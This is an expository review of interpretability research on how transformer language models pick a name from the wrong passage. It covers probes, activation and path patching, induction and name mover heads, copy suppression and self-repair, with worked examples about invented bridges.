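# Circuit-level accounts of language models answering with an entity from the wrong passage

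## What the error is and how it is studied inside a model

A language model that has several passages in its prompt can answer a question with a name from the wrong one. For example, a prompt might contain two one-sentence passages about invented bridges. Passage A is "The Alder Bridge was designed by Marta Klein", and passage B is "The Birch Bridge was designed by Tomas Reyes". The prompt ends with "The Alder Bridge was designed by", and the model answers "Tomas". The answer looks plausible because Tomas Reyes is a designer named in the prompt, but he designed the Birch Bridge.

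This is a wrong-passage answer, meaning an answer of the right type that appears in the prompt but belongs to a different passage from the one the question is about. Marta Klein is the target entity and passage A the target passage. Tomas Reyes is the rival entity and passage B the rival passage.

Prompts like this occur in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a collection of documents and puts the results in front of the question. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) give a natural counterpart to the bridges, in which the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" appears next to a sentence with the birth date of his son Robert. They also found that the irrelevant passages a search system ranks highest tend to be the most distracting. Only tests on real documents can show how often real systems then name the wrong entity.

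### Errors that look similar

The same prompt can produce other errors. A model can answer from memory. Its weights store many facts from training, so for a famous bridge it might name the real designer whatever the passages said. Using invented bridges rules this out, as does drawing new pairs for every trial, which Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) do in *Legible Failures*. A model can also make up a name that appears in no passage, such as "Ingrid", or refuse by replying that the text does not name the designer. Refusing is a mistake here because passage A names the designer. It is correct when no passage contains the answer, and Amiraz and colleagues instruct their models to abstain in that case.

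*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classifies the failures of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on questions where the passage in the prompt was guaranteed to contain the answer. In 73% of the failures, the model produced text unrelated to the passage, and in 7% it refused to answer. In 8%, it gave the wrong entity from the passage, as when it named Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*. These wrong-entity errors are similar to answering from the wrong passage, but not the same, because the wrong entity came from the same passage as the right one.

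### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and its MLP (a small feed-forward network) then works on each position by itself. In symbols, with $x^{l}$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $l$:

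$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}) + \text{MLP}\big(x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l})\big)$$

The last token of the prompt, "by" in the example, is the answer position. There the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix and obtains a logit for every token in its vocabulary, that is, a score which it afterwards turns into a probability. Because the layers only add, the final vector is a sum, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, point out that this lets researchers split a prediction into the contributions of single components. (Models also rescale the vector as they go, a complication that most analyses set aside or hold fixed.)

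Each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Because the question comes after the passages, the model has to process both passages before anything in its input indicates which bridge the question will be about. It must therefore either link Marta to the Alder Bridge as it processes the passages or work out the link afterwards from the representations it formed at the passage positions.

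An attention head is easiest to understand as two operations. The first decides where the head reads. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it may look at, and it compares them. The better the match, the more weight that position gets, and the weights add up to one. The second operation decides what the head writes: it takes the vector at each position, transforms it with a value matrix and an output matrix, and adds the weighted total to the residual stream. For a head at position $i$ that reads positions $j$:

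$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The four $W$ matrices are fixed after training, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes the query side as a pointer and the key side as an address. Suppose a head at "by" puts 0.7 of its weight on "Tomas" and 0.2 on "Marta". Information from both names then enters the residual stream at the answer position, with much more coming from "Tomas". Because the weights add up to one, more weight on "Tomas" leaves less available for "Marta".

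The first operation is easy to inspect, because anyone can plot a head's attention weights. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the second one the opaque half, because the head writes a dense vector whose coordinates have no obvious human meaning. A plot of "by" attending to "Tomas" therefore shows where the head reads but not what it does with the name. The head may raise Tomas's logit, lower it, or write something else entirely. The vector at "Tomas" may also hold more than the word itself by the time a middle layer reads it, since earlier layers may have added information about the Birch Bridge.

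A circuit is a set of attention heads and other components, and the connections between them, that together carry out one task. Of these components, researchers have studied induction heads the longest. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and promotes the token that followed it.

### The tools

Most of the studies score the model's choice by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Marta" minus the logit of "Tomas" at the answer position. A positive difference means the model prefers the right name. A single logit has no fixed scale and can mislead. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how different kinds of context affect the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Adding "The capital of France is Paris" before the prompt raised the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8. The added sentence may help by showing the model what sort of answer to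 give. But the increase doesn't show whether the logit of "Paris" rose by even more, which is what matters when studying wrong-passage answers.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) use two such margins to sort errors. The first compares the best candidate answer with the best token that is not a candidate, and the second compares the correct candidate with its strongest rival. If Marta and Tomas are the only candidates, a wrong-passage answer has a positive first margin and a negative second one. A refusal or a made-up name has a negative first margin.

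Direct logit attribution applies the same score to a single component. It calculates how much one head's output at the answer position directly changes the two names' logits. A head that adds 0.4 to Marta's logit and 1.9 to Tomas's lowers the difference by 1.5. The method leaves out the head's indirect effects through later layers that use its output, so Kukreja and colleagues treat it as a measure of direction and make no claim about cause.

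The logit lens reads an intermediate layer's state as if it were the final one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it gives an aggregate view of the residual stream, whereas direct logit attribution isolates one contribution. If the lens ranks Marta higher after layer 18 and Tomas higher after layer 22, for example, the layers in between are worth examining more closely. The lens assumes that intermediate layers represent words in the same way as the last one, which Zhang and colleagues warn is only approximately true.

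A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's internal state. For example, researchers might collect the residual stream at "by" from hundreds of bridge prompts and train the probe to predict the right designer. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the internal state contains that information, but the model may not use it. Different methods of reading the internal state also give different results on individual cases. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined wrong answers where the right one was still readable inside the model. The logit lens and a second, tuned method picked out sets of cases with an overlap of only 0.36 to 0.59, where 1 means identical sets.

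Testing whether a component matters requires intervening on it. In ablation, researchers replace a head's output with zeros or with an average over other prompts, then check whether the logit difference changes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, warn that zeroing a head can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and that later components may compensate for the missing head, making an important head seem unimportant.

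Activation patching, or interchange intervention, replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run. For the bridges, the second run could use the same two passages but end with "The Birch Bridge was designed by". A researcher copies the state at "by" after some layer from the second run into the first. If the first run now answers "Tomas" instead of "Marta", the copied state already contained the information that determines the answer. If the answer doesn't change, that information has not yet reached that position, and the researcher tries a later layer. Zhang and colleagues rate interventions such as ablation and patching as strong evidence about causes, probes as weak evidence, and the logit lens as only correlational. Interventions also require the most computation, since each one takes a new run of the model.

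### Three steps, and how they come apart

The model must do three things to output "Marta". It must encode which designer goes with which bridge in the passages, Marta with Alder and Tomas with Birch. It must select the designer of the bridge in the question. It must then carry that name to the output, where the name's logit must be higher than that of every other token, including "Tomas".

To test how a model encodes the entities, researchers swap its internal states at the names inside the passages and check whether the answer changes to match. To study selection, they measure attention, remove copying heads, or swap states at later positions. The swaps in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguish models' use of an entity's place in a list from their use of pointers to the entity itself. To track the last step, researchers use the logit lens and direct logit attribution, which score the names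 as the model forms its output.

It is impossible to tell from the wrong output alone which step failed. The clearest demonstration comes from the toy models in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026). One design lost the correct answer at the position where it was needed and performed close to chance. Other designs kept the answer almost perfectly readable but still read from the wrong slot, in up to 87% of the cases where the two slots could be distinguished.

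Karim and colleagues looked for the second pattern in open models of two to three billion parameters. Their prompts give one value to KEY1 and another to KEY2, put hundreds of filler tokens after each, and ask for KEY1. Depending on the model and the distance, 65% to 100% of the errors were a wrong candidate, and the rest were not a candidate. On wrong-candidate trials with Qwen2.5-3B and 256 filler tokens, a probe on the last layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. But the template always asks for KEY1, so a probe could do well by tracking the first value, without using any information that depends on the question.

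Ravulapalli and colleagues closed that gap with a control. Their prompts listed eight pairs, added 64 random tokens, and asked about one pair. When they kept the list fixed and changed only the question, the probe's reading followed the question more often than expected by chance on 15 of 16 models. When a model answered incorrectly, the probe found the right answer about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random pick from the list. Pushing the residual stream toward the probe's reading raised accuracy on all eight models they tried, which suggests that the signal can affect the output.

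So some errors arise after the model has found the right answer, but the probe could read the correct link in only 32% of errors. In the rest, the model may have lost the link or never selected it, or the probe may have been too simple to read it. Results from the strongest models don't settle the question either, because those models made too few mistakes to measure. Qwen2.5-14B was right on 97.9% of trials.

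Most studies of this error use open models because ablation and patching require access to a model's internal states, which companies do not provide for their closed models. They use templated prompts because patching works best when two prompts match token for token and differ only in the detail under study, and ordinary documents seldom come in such pairs. Ferrando and colleagues list the labour of designing templates among the main drawbacks of circuit analysis, and Zhang and colleagues add that the circuit found depends on the contrast built into the prompts. Ravulapalli and colleagues limited their names to words that the model treats as a single token, so that one logit represents the whole answer. In a real report on the Alder Bridge, Klein's name might come two paragraphs after the bridge's, with a contractor and a mayor mentioned in between. Karim and colleagues do not claim that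 their mechanism explains failures on documents like that, and leave the question to be tested.

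## How copying heads choose a name in small dissected models

Researchers first worked out how attention heads copy from a prompt in models small enough to analyze head by head. Two kinds of head from that early work, induction heads and name mover heads, also appear in later research on wrong answers. A name mover head copies a name that other heads have directed it to.

### The induction head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's logit. Random sequences make a good test because the model cannot have learned them in training, so it can continue them only by copying.

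The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a prompt contains "Marta Klein" and later "Marta" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Klein" attends one position back and adds the information that "Marta" came before to the residual stream at "Klein". In a later layer, the query of an induction head at the second "Marta" matches keys containing that information, so the head attends to "Klein" and raises its logit. A standard one-layer transformer cannot form an induction head because the information about the previous token must be added before the induction head computes its keys. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the preceding token's key, one-layer models also became much better at using earlier text.

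In the bridge prompt, the induction head works at "by", the answer position. The previous-token head has marked both "Marta" and "Tomas" with "by", because both names come directly after that word. The query therefore matches both keys, and the induction head promotes both names. Matching more words would distinguish the two names only if the match reached the fifth word back, "Alder", because "Bridge was designed by" occurs in both passages.

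Olsson and colleagues recorded a similar error on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". During the short period of training when induction heads form, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" in that phrase because it now predicted "Dursley". The matching word "Mrs" was enough for the model to copy a name of the right type from elsewhere in the text. The link to induction heads rests on timing here, so it is suggestive rather than proven.

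The training text helps to explain why models learn to copy this way. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the formation of induction heads depends on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens repeat and how reliable the repetition is. Where repetition is reliable, a model can predict the next token well by copying what followed the current token last time. This works badly when two passages have the same wording but different names, because "by" is then followed by a different name in each.

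### Partial matches

A head that compares several tokens at once has to weigh a full match against a nearly full one. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied this in small transformers trained on Markov chains, artificial sequences in which the last few tokens determine the probabilities for the next. They proved that a two-layer induction circuit can give every earlier position a weight that grows exponentially with the amount of matching text before it. Let $M_s$ be the set of distances back at which the text before position $s$ agrees with the current text, and let $\beta_r$ be the importance the circuit gives to agreement at distance $r$. Leaving out a constant that a start-of-sequence token can add, the weight of position $s$ and the probability of the next token $m$ are

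$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M_s} \beta_r\Big), \qquad P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = m} w_s}{\sum_s w_s}$$

If every word in the bridge prompt is one token and the circuit compares five tokens, the text before "Marta" agrees at all five distances and the text before "Tomas" agrees at the first four. The four shared terms cancel, so Marta's weight is $e^{\beta_5}$ times Tomas's. Marta gets 73% of their combined weight when $\beta_5 = 1$ and 95% when $\beta_5 = 3$. A circuit that compares only four tokens gives the two names equal weight.

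The rival name gets some support unless the weights are very large. D'Angelo and colleagues show that counting partial matches can improve a model's predictions, because exact matches are often too rare to predict from. Their trained transformers developed the predicted attention patterns. But the bridge question needs an exact match on "Alder", and partial matches support the wrong designer.

Markov chains contain no names or passages, so heads in a real language model may behave differently. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on text from four novels. He found 107 heads that clearly favoured positions where a single token matched. For 101 of them, the preference became at least 1.5 times as strong as the match got longer.

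However, match length did not fully determine which occurrence a head copied from. Oskin picked out sixteen heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word and help to predict what comes next. He compared them with a rule that always takes the occurrence with the longest match. The heads and the rule selected the same occurrence only about half the time. When they differed and the heads were right, the occurrence the heads used usually shared no preceding tokens with the current text. These heads must use something other than neighbouring words, possibly information that earlier layers have added about the content. Such information could help a model find Marta in a passage worded differently from the question.

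### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the first detailed account of how a language model chooses between two names in its prompt. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. The model was GPT-2 small, released in 2019, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of prompts, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

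A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this.

The main method was path patching, a variant of activation patching that isolates one connection at a time. In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head spreads through every later head, so the researcher cannot tell which of them passed it on. In path patching, the researcher first runs the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Ben went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The researcher then replaces one head's output with its output from the altered sentence and holds all other heads at their original outputs, so the change can reach a chosen destination only directly or through MLPs. In a last run, the researcher inserts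 only what arrived at that destination and measures how far the logit difference falls.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. The heads with the largest positive direct effect were three **name mover heads** in layers 9 and 10. At the answer position, these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. The more they attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote in the direction of its logit. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers simulated full attention to a single name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

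A name mover would copy "John" just as readily, so something else has to direct it to "Mary". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four **S-inhibition heads** in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, John). Like the name movers, they act at the answer position, where they attend mainly to the second "John". Their output changes the name movers' queries to reduce attention to "John", which leaves more attention for "Mary".

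That output carries two signals: which name to avoid, and where its first occurrence stands. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The resulting logit differences fit a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the name signal, with 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal therefore counts more than twice as much as the name signal. With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16. The name movers still copied properly, but their queries now directed them to the first "John", so they copied the wrong name.

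The S-inhibition heads get the position from earlier heads at the second "John". **Duplicate-token heads** attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position. **Induction heads** attend from the second "John" to the token after the first one, using information that two previous-token heads wrote there. In this circuit, the induction heads mainly pass on to later heads that "John" is repeated and where it first occurred. A head that meets the definition of an induction head on random tokens can therefore serve a different function in a sentence.

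These classes make up 16 of the 26 heads, three of which have weaker or more diffuse attention patterns. The other ten are negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when the main name movers are missing.

The rule behind this circuit does not determine the answer to the bridge question. Marta and Tomas each appear once, so neither is a repeated name to discard. "Alder" does repeat, and a duplicate-token head at its second occurrence could point back to the first. But the model would then have to use the repeated name to find the passage to read from, instead of avoiding that name as it does in the store sentence. It would also have to get from the Alder Bridge to Marta, a step the store sentence doesn't require. Name movers may well copy "Marta" or "Tomas" at the end, but the part of the circuit that directs them to one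 name or the other would have to be different.

### Request first, then retrieval

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, looked for a pattern that holds across many tasks. They built 15 tasks in which a model has to find an item in its prompt, including translation, answering questions about stories, and matching variables to values in code. They tested 18 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a context, such as a story, and a request, such as a question about the city where it takes place.

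Variengien and Winsor copied the residual stream at the answer position from one prompt into another, one layer at a time. In a bridge version of the experiment, the first prompt could contain the usual two passages and ask about the Birch Bridge, so the answer is "Tomas". The second prompt could say that Elena designed the Alder Bridge and Paulo the Birch Bridge, and ask about the Alder Bridge. Copying the state at "by" from the first prompt into the second at an early layer should leave the answer as "Elena". Copying it at a late layer should change the answer to "Tomas", a name that is not in the second prompt. At a middle layer, Variengien and Winsor's account predicts "Paulo", because the copied state would contain the request for the designer of the Birch Bridge but not yet the answer, and the later layers would carry out that request on the second prompt's passages.

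Variengien and Winsor saw this middle stage on most of their tasks. They analyzed only the 106 combinations of model and task where the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of them, the answer that combined one prompt's request with the other prompt's context reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. In Pythia-2.8b, the effect on story questions was strongest around layer 16. In all models that could do this task, it appeared between 40% and 80% of the way through the layers. It also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the copied state does not depend on the question's position.

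The result separates two possible sources of a wrong-passage answer: the model could assemble the wrong request, or it could assemble the right one and retrieve the wrong name. The story questions provide little evidence about which happens when there are several candidates of the same type. Each story had only one city, one main character and one job, so the type of answer was enough to identify the right one. Some of the other tasks did include competing candidates, such as a translation task with several named scientists.

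In another experiment, Variengien and Winsor added text to the story prompts, before the question, saying that "the next story is located in a city named" some other place. The accuracy of Pythia-410m, one of the smaller models, dropped from 97% to zero. They then replaced its middle-layer state at the answer position with the state from a clean prompt about a different story, and accuracy rose to 70.5%. The model must still have been able to retrieve the right city from the story in most of these cases, so the added text mainly interfered before the retrieval step. But the added text also included an instruction, and a second passage about another bridge might interfere differently.

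The model may form its request before the answer position. Variengien and Winsor suspected that much of the computation happens at the question's tokens and that attention then moves the result to the last token. Oskin's tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B suggest the same. When several passages of the same form competed, the models used the one that was available when they processed the question's key word. They did not use a passage added later until they had processed the question again. If this holds for the bridges, part of the choice happens at the second "Alder", several tokens before "by".

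Variengien and Winsor found that different heads in Pythia-2.8b retrieved different answers. One head in layer 22 contributed directly to the answer when the city was Cusco but did almost nothing for other cities. The same two stages can therefore appear across many prompts even though different heads carry them out, so a head that retrieves "Marta" in one prompt may not copy designers' names in general.

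### Copying tokens and copying whole names

Names are often longer than one token, a case that early accounts of induction mostly did not cover. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models of seven to eight billion parameters and found two kinds of copying head. Token induction heads copy the next token, as in the original account. Concept induction heads attend to the last token of a word or name, which holds information about the whole of it, and copy that information all at once. To begin copying "Marta Klein", a token head would attend to "Marta" and a concept head to "Klein".

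To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues built prompts in which a random sequence appeared twice, with a name of several tokens after the first copy. They patched one head at a time at the end of the second copy, just before the name would start again, and measured whether the head raised the probability of the name's second token. A head that helps with the second token before the model has produced the first probably carries information about more than one token. Few of the heads that scored highest on this test were also among the highest scorers at copying random tokens.

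Removing heads confirmed the split between token heads and concept heads. After Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top token heads with averages, Llama-2-7b failed to copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing the concept heads damaged translation but left literal copying intact. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, changing the order and some of the words. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b but less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

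The model could still copy English words after either kind of head was removed, because the other kind could copy them. The same may be true of designers' names. If token heads and concept heads both promote "Tomas", removing one kind might not correct the answer. The two kinds could also promote different names, with a token head promoting "Tomas" because of the matching words and a concept head promoting "Klein". Feucht and colleagues did not test this, since their copying prompts contained no second name of the same type.

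In experiments on translation prompts, concept heads carried the word to translate, and function-vector heads carried the task. When researchers moved the outputs of concept heads from one prompt into another, the model translated the first prompt's word into the second prompt's target language. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads changed the target language but kept the word. This matters for copying studies because removing function-vector heads may make a model fail at a task even when its copying is intact. In the three models that *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares, removing function-vector heads harmed performance on tasks learned from a few examples more than removing induction heads did.

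The case for induction heads is stronger on literal sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at continuing artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Kukreja and colleagues found that copying weakened but continued when they removed the earlier matching phrase.

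### What one template can establish

Wang and colleagues studied the indirect object circuit with matched sentences built from a template, which let them trace a causal path from the repeated "John" to the final logits and estimate the strength of each signal along it. They removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This takes out the information about which name repeats but keeps whatever all the sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why GPT-2 small prefers Mary to John, but not why it produces a name at all.

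Reported success rates on the task vary, which may be partly due to differences in scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, while Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences. Their figure compares only two names. A model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still put a word such as "the" first, which a stricter score would count as a mistake.

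A high score also doesn't mean that a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues removed everything outside their 26 heads, the logit difference stayed at 87% of the full model's, a measure they call faithfulness. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers came at least as close to the full model. To look for missing parts, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. Both got worse by the same amount when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the combinations that produced the largest gap found some where the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

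The circuit was also incomplete for sentences that differed only slightly from the templates. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The model made far more mistakes when repetition no longer singled out one name, which supports their claim that it relies on repetition. But the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name.

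Dissecting the bridge prompt would require comparing the two questions, rather than prompts with and without a repeated name. The order of the passages should also vary, because otherwise an internal state that represents "the second designer" would look the same as one that represents "the designer of the Birch Bridge".

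## Heads that suppress copied names and heads that compensate for removed ones

Two groups of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit make copying harder to study. The negative name movers suppress a copied name even when it is correct, and the backup name movers take over the copying when the main name movers are removed.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained the negative name movers by studying one of them, L10H7, on ordinary web text. (The label means head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero.) They describe its main role in three steps:

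1. Earlier layers already predict a token that occurs somewhere in the prompt.
2. The head attends to that earlier occurrence.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

For example, in "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. In a sample from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect, 80% fit these three steps.

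McDougall and colleagues also tested the head's weights without any prompts. To see what the head writes, they calculated, for each token in the vocabulary, how every logit would change if the head attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. To see what the head attends to, they used the direction that predicts a token as the query and every token in the vocabulary as a possible key. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token itself. The match was much less reliable when the query contained the token as an input word, so the head seems to respond to predictions and not just to repeated words.

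To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they replaced everything else it does with averages. The head could then read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and it could only lower the logit of the token it read. Let $D_{\text{MA}}$ be the average change in the model's output probabilities when they removed the head's direct effect completely, and $D_{\text{CS}}$ the change when they kept only copy suppression. Then

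$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{MA}}} = 76.9\%$$

The remaining effect is unexplained, and the account does not predict how strongly the head will act in a given text.

The evidence for L11H10, another negative name mover, is less complete. This head also lowers the score of the correct name in the store sentences about Mary and John. It comes one layer after L10H7, so it has less suppression left to do when L10H7 has already lowered a name's score, and it partly compensates when L10H7 is removed. In GPT-2 medium, the weight test for attention identified two of the three heads that most opposed the correct name. Pythia models showed weaker examples.

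### Prediction and truth

Copy suppression can help or hurt in the bridge prompt. Suppose the earlier layers have copied the wrong name, so "Tomas" has a logit of 12 and "Marta" 11.5. A suppressing head attends mostly to "Tomas" and lowers its logit by 1, while lowering Marta's by only 0.2. "Marta" now leads by 11.3 to 11, and the model gives the right answer. If the earlier layers had instead copied correctly and "Marta" led by 12 to 11.5, the head would mostly suppress "Marta" and put "Tomas" ahead. Suppression can change which name leads only when their logits are close. In the store sentences, McDougall and colleagues found that it was too weak to change the top prediction.

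Models can learn to copy names before they learn to suppress them. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on store sentences at different points in training. For a short period the models preferred the repeated name, "John", and the model with 160 million parameters chose the right name only 32% of the time. Some heads were already copying "John", but the head that later did most to suppress that name gave it less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, the head's attention to "John" had risen to 85% and the model's accuracy was recovering. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced only this head's weights in the early model with its final weights, accuracy rose to 69%. They selected the head by its effect on this one task, so it may not suppress copying as generally as L10H7 does.

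Researchers have disagreed about whether suppressing heads respond to falsehood. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false name in 96% of cases. Heads L10H7 and L11H10 supported the true answer more than any others, by attending to the false name and lowering its logit without raising that of the true one. Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to the false name by five increased the share to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

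The copied name was false in every prompt, so these results fit two explanations. The heads might suppress a name because it conflicts with what the model learned in training, or they might suppress any name the model is about to copy.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, distinguished between the two explanations by putting the true name in the prompt, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple". If the heads only corrected falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference. But GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to the name by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and its other answers were mostly words like "the" and "also". Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads more likely suppress copying in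 general. Multiplying attention by ten is a large change, but doing the same to randomly chosen heads in GPT-2 small mostly left its answers to the false prompts unchanged.

They also found that many subjects contained the true answer, so the model could copy it from the prompt. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, noticed the same problem and give "Honda Aviator" as an example. When the two heads' attention was multiplied by ten, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of cases where the subject contained it and in 23% of the others. In 45% of those other cases, it gave neither the true name nor the false one. Suppressing a wrong name helps only if the right name is the next most likely answer. In the bridge prompt, "Marta" would have to rank just below "Tomas".

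The effect of these heads also depends on the prompt's wording. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". This raised GPT-2 small's share of true answers from 5% to 50% without any change to the heads, partly because the model could no longer continue a repeated sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found only one head that strongly favoured the false name, while support for the true name was spread over several heads. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two that most supported the true name, increased the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The computation may be spread over more heads in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

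A head that suppresses copied names in one setting can act differently in another. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the copied name when the answer was a place and the true name when the answer was a language. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several correct answers, where a model has to avoid repeating answers it has already given. Most heads both promoted and suppressed tokens, and those that did more of one tended to do more of the other.

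### Self-repair

If a suppressing head lowers the logit for "Tomas" because earlier heads have copied the name, removing those earlier heads also weakens the suppression. The logit then falls by less than the removed heads had added. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for removed ones.

McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair in the store sentences by removing the name movers. The suppressing heads L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of it, and backup name movers also contributed. When the name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers makes the suppressing heads attend to the name less, so they lower its logit less. It also makes the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit.

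Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when no heads are missing, even though the term "backup" suggests that they act only when other heads fail. They start copying in the store sentences too if they receive the internal state that the name movers normally read. Both groups may respond to the same signal that a name is needed, with the earlier heads normally changing that signal before the later ones read it.

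Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. For each head, they calculated its direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced its output with its output on unrelated text and measured how much the logit changed. With $\Delta\text{DE}$ for the change in the head's direct effect,

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

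If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to how far the logit fell when the head was removed. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

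Some of the repair comes from normalisation, which requires no later head to respond at all. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number $S$ that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

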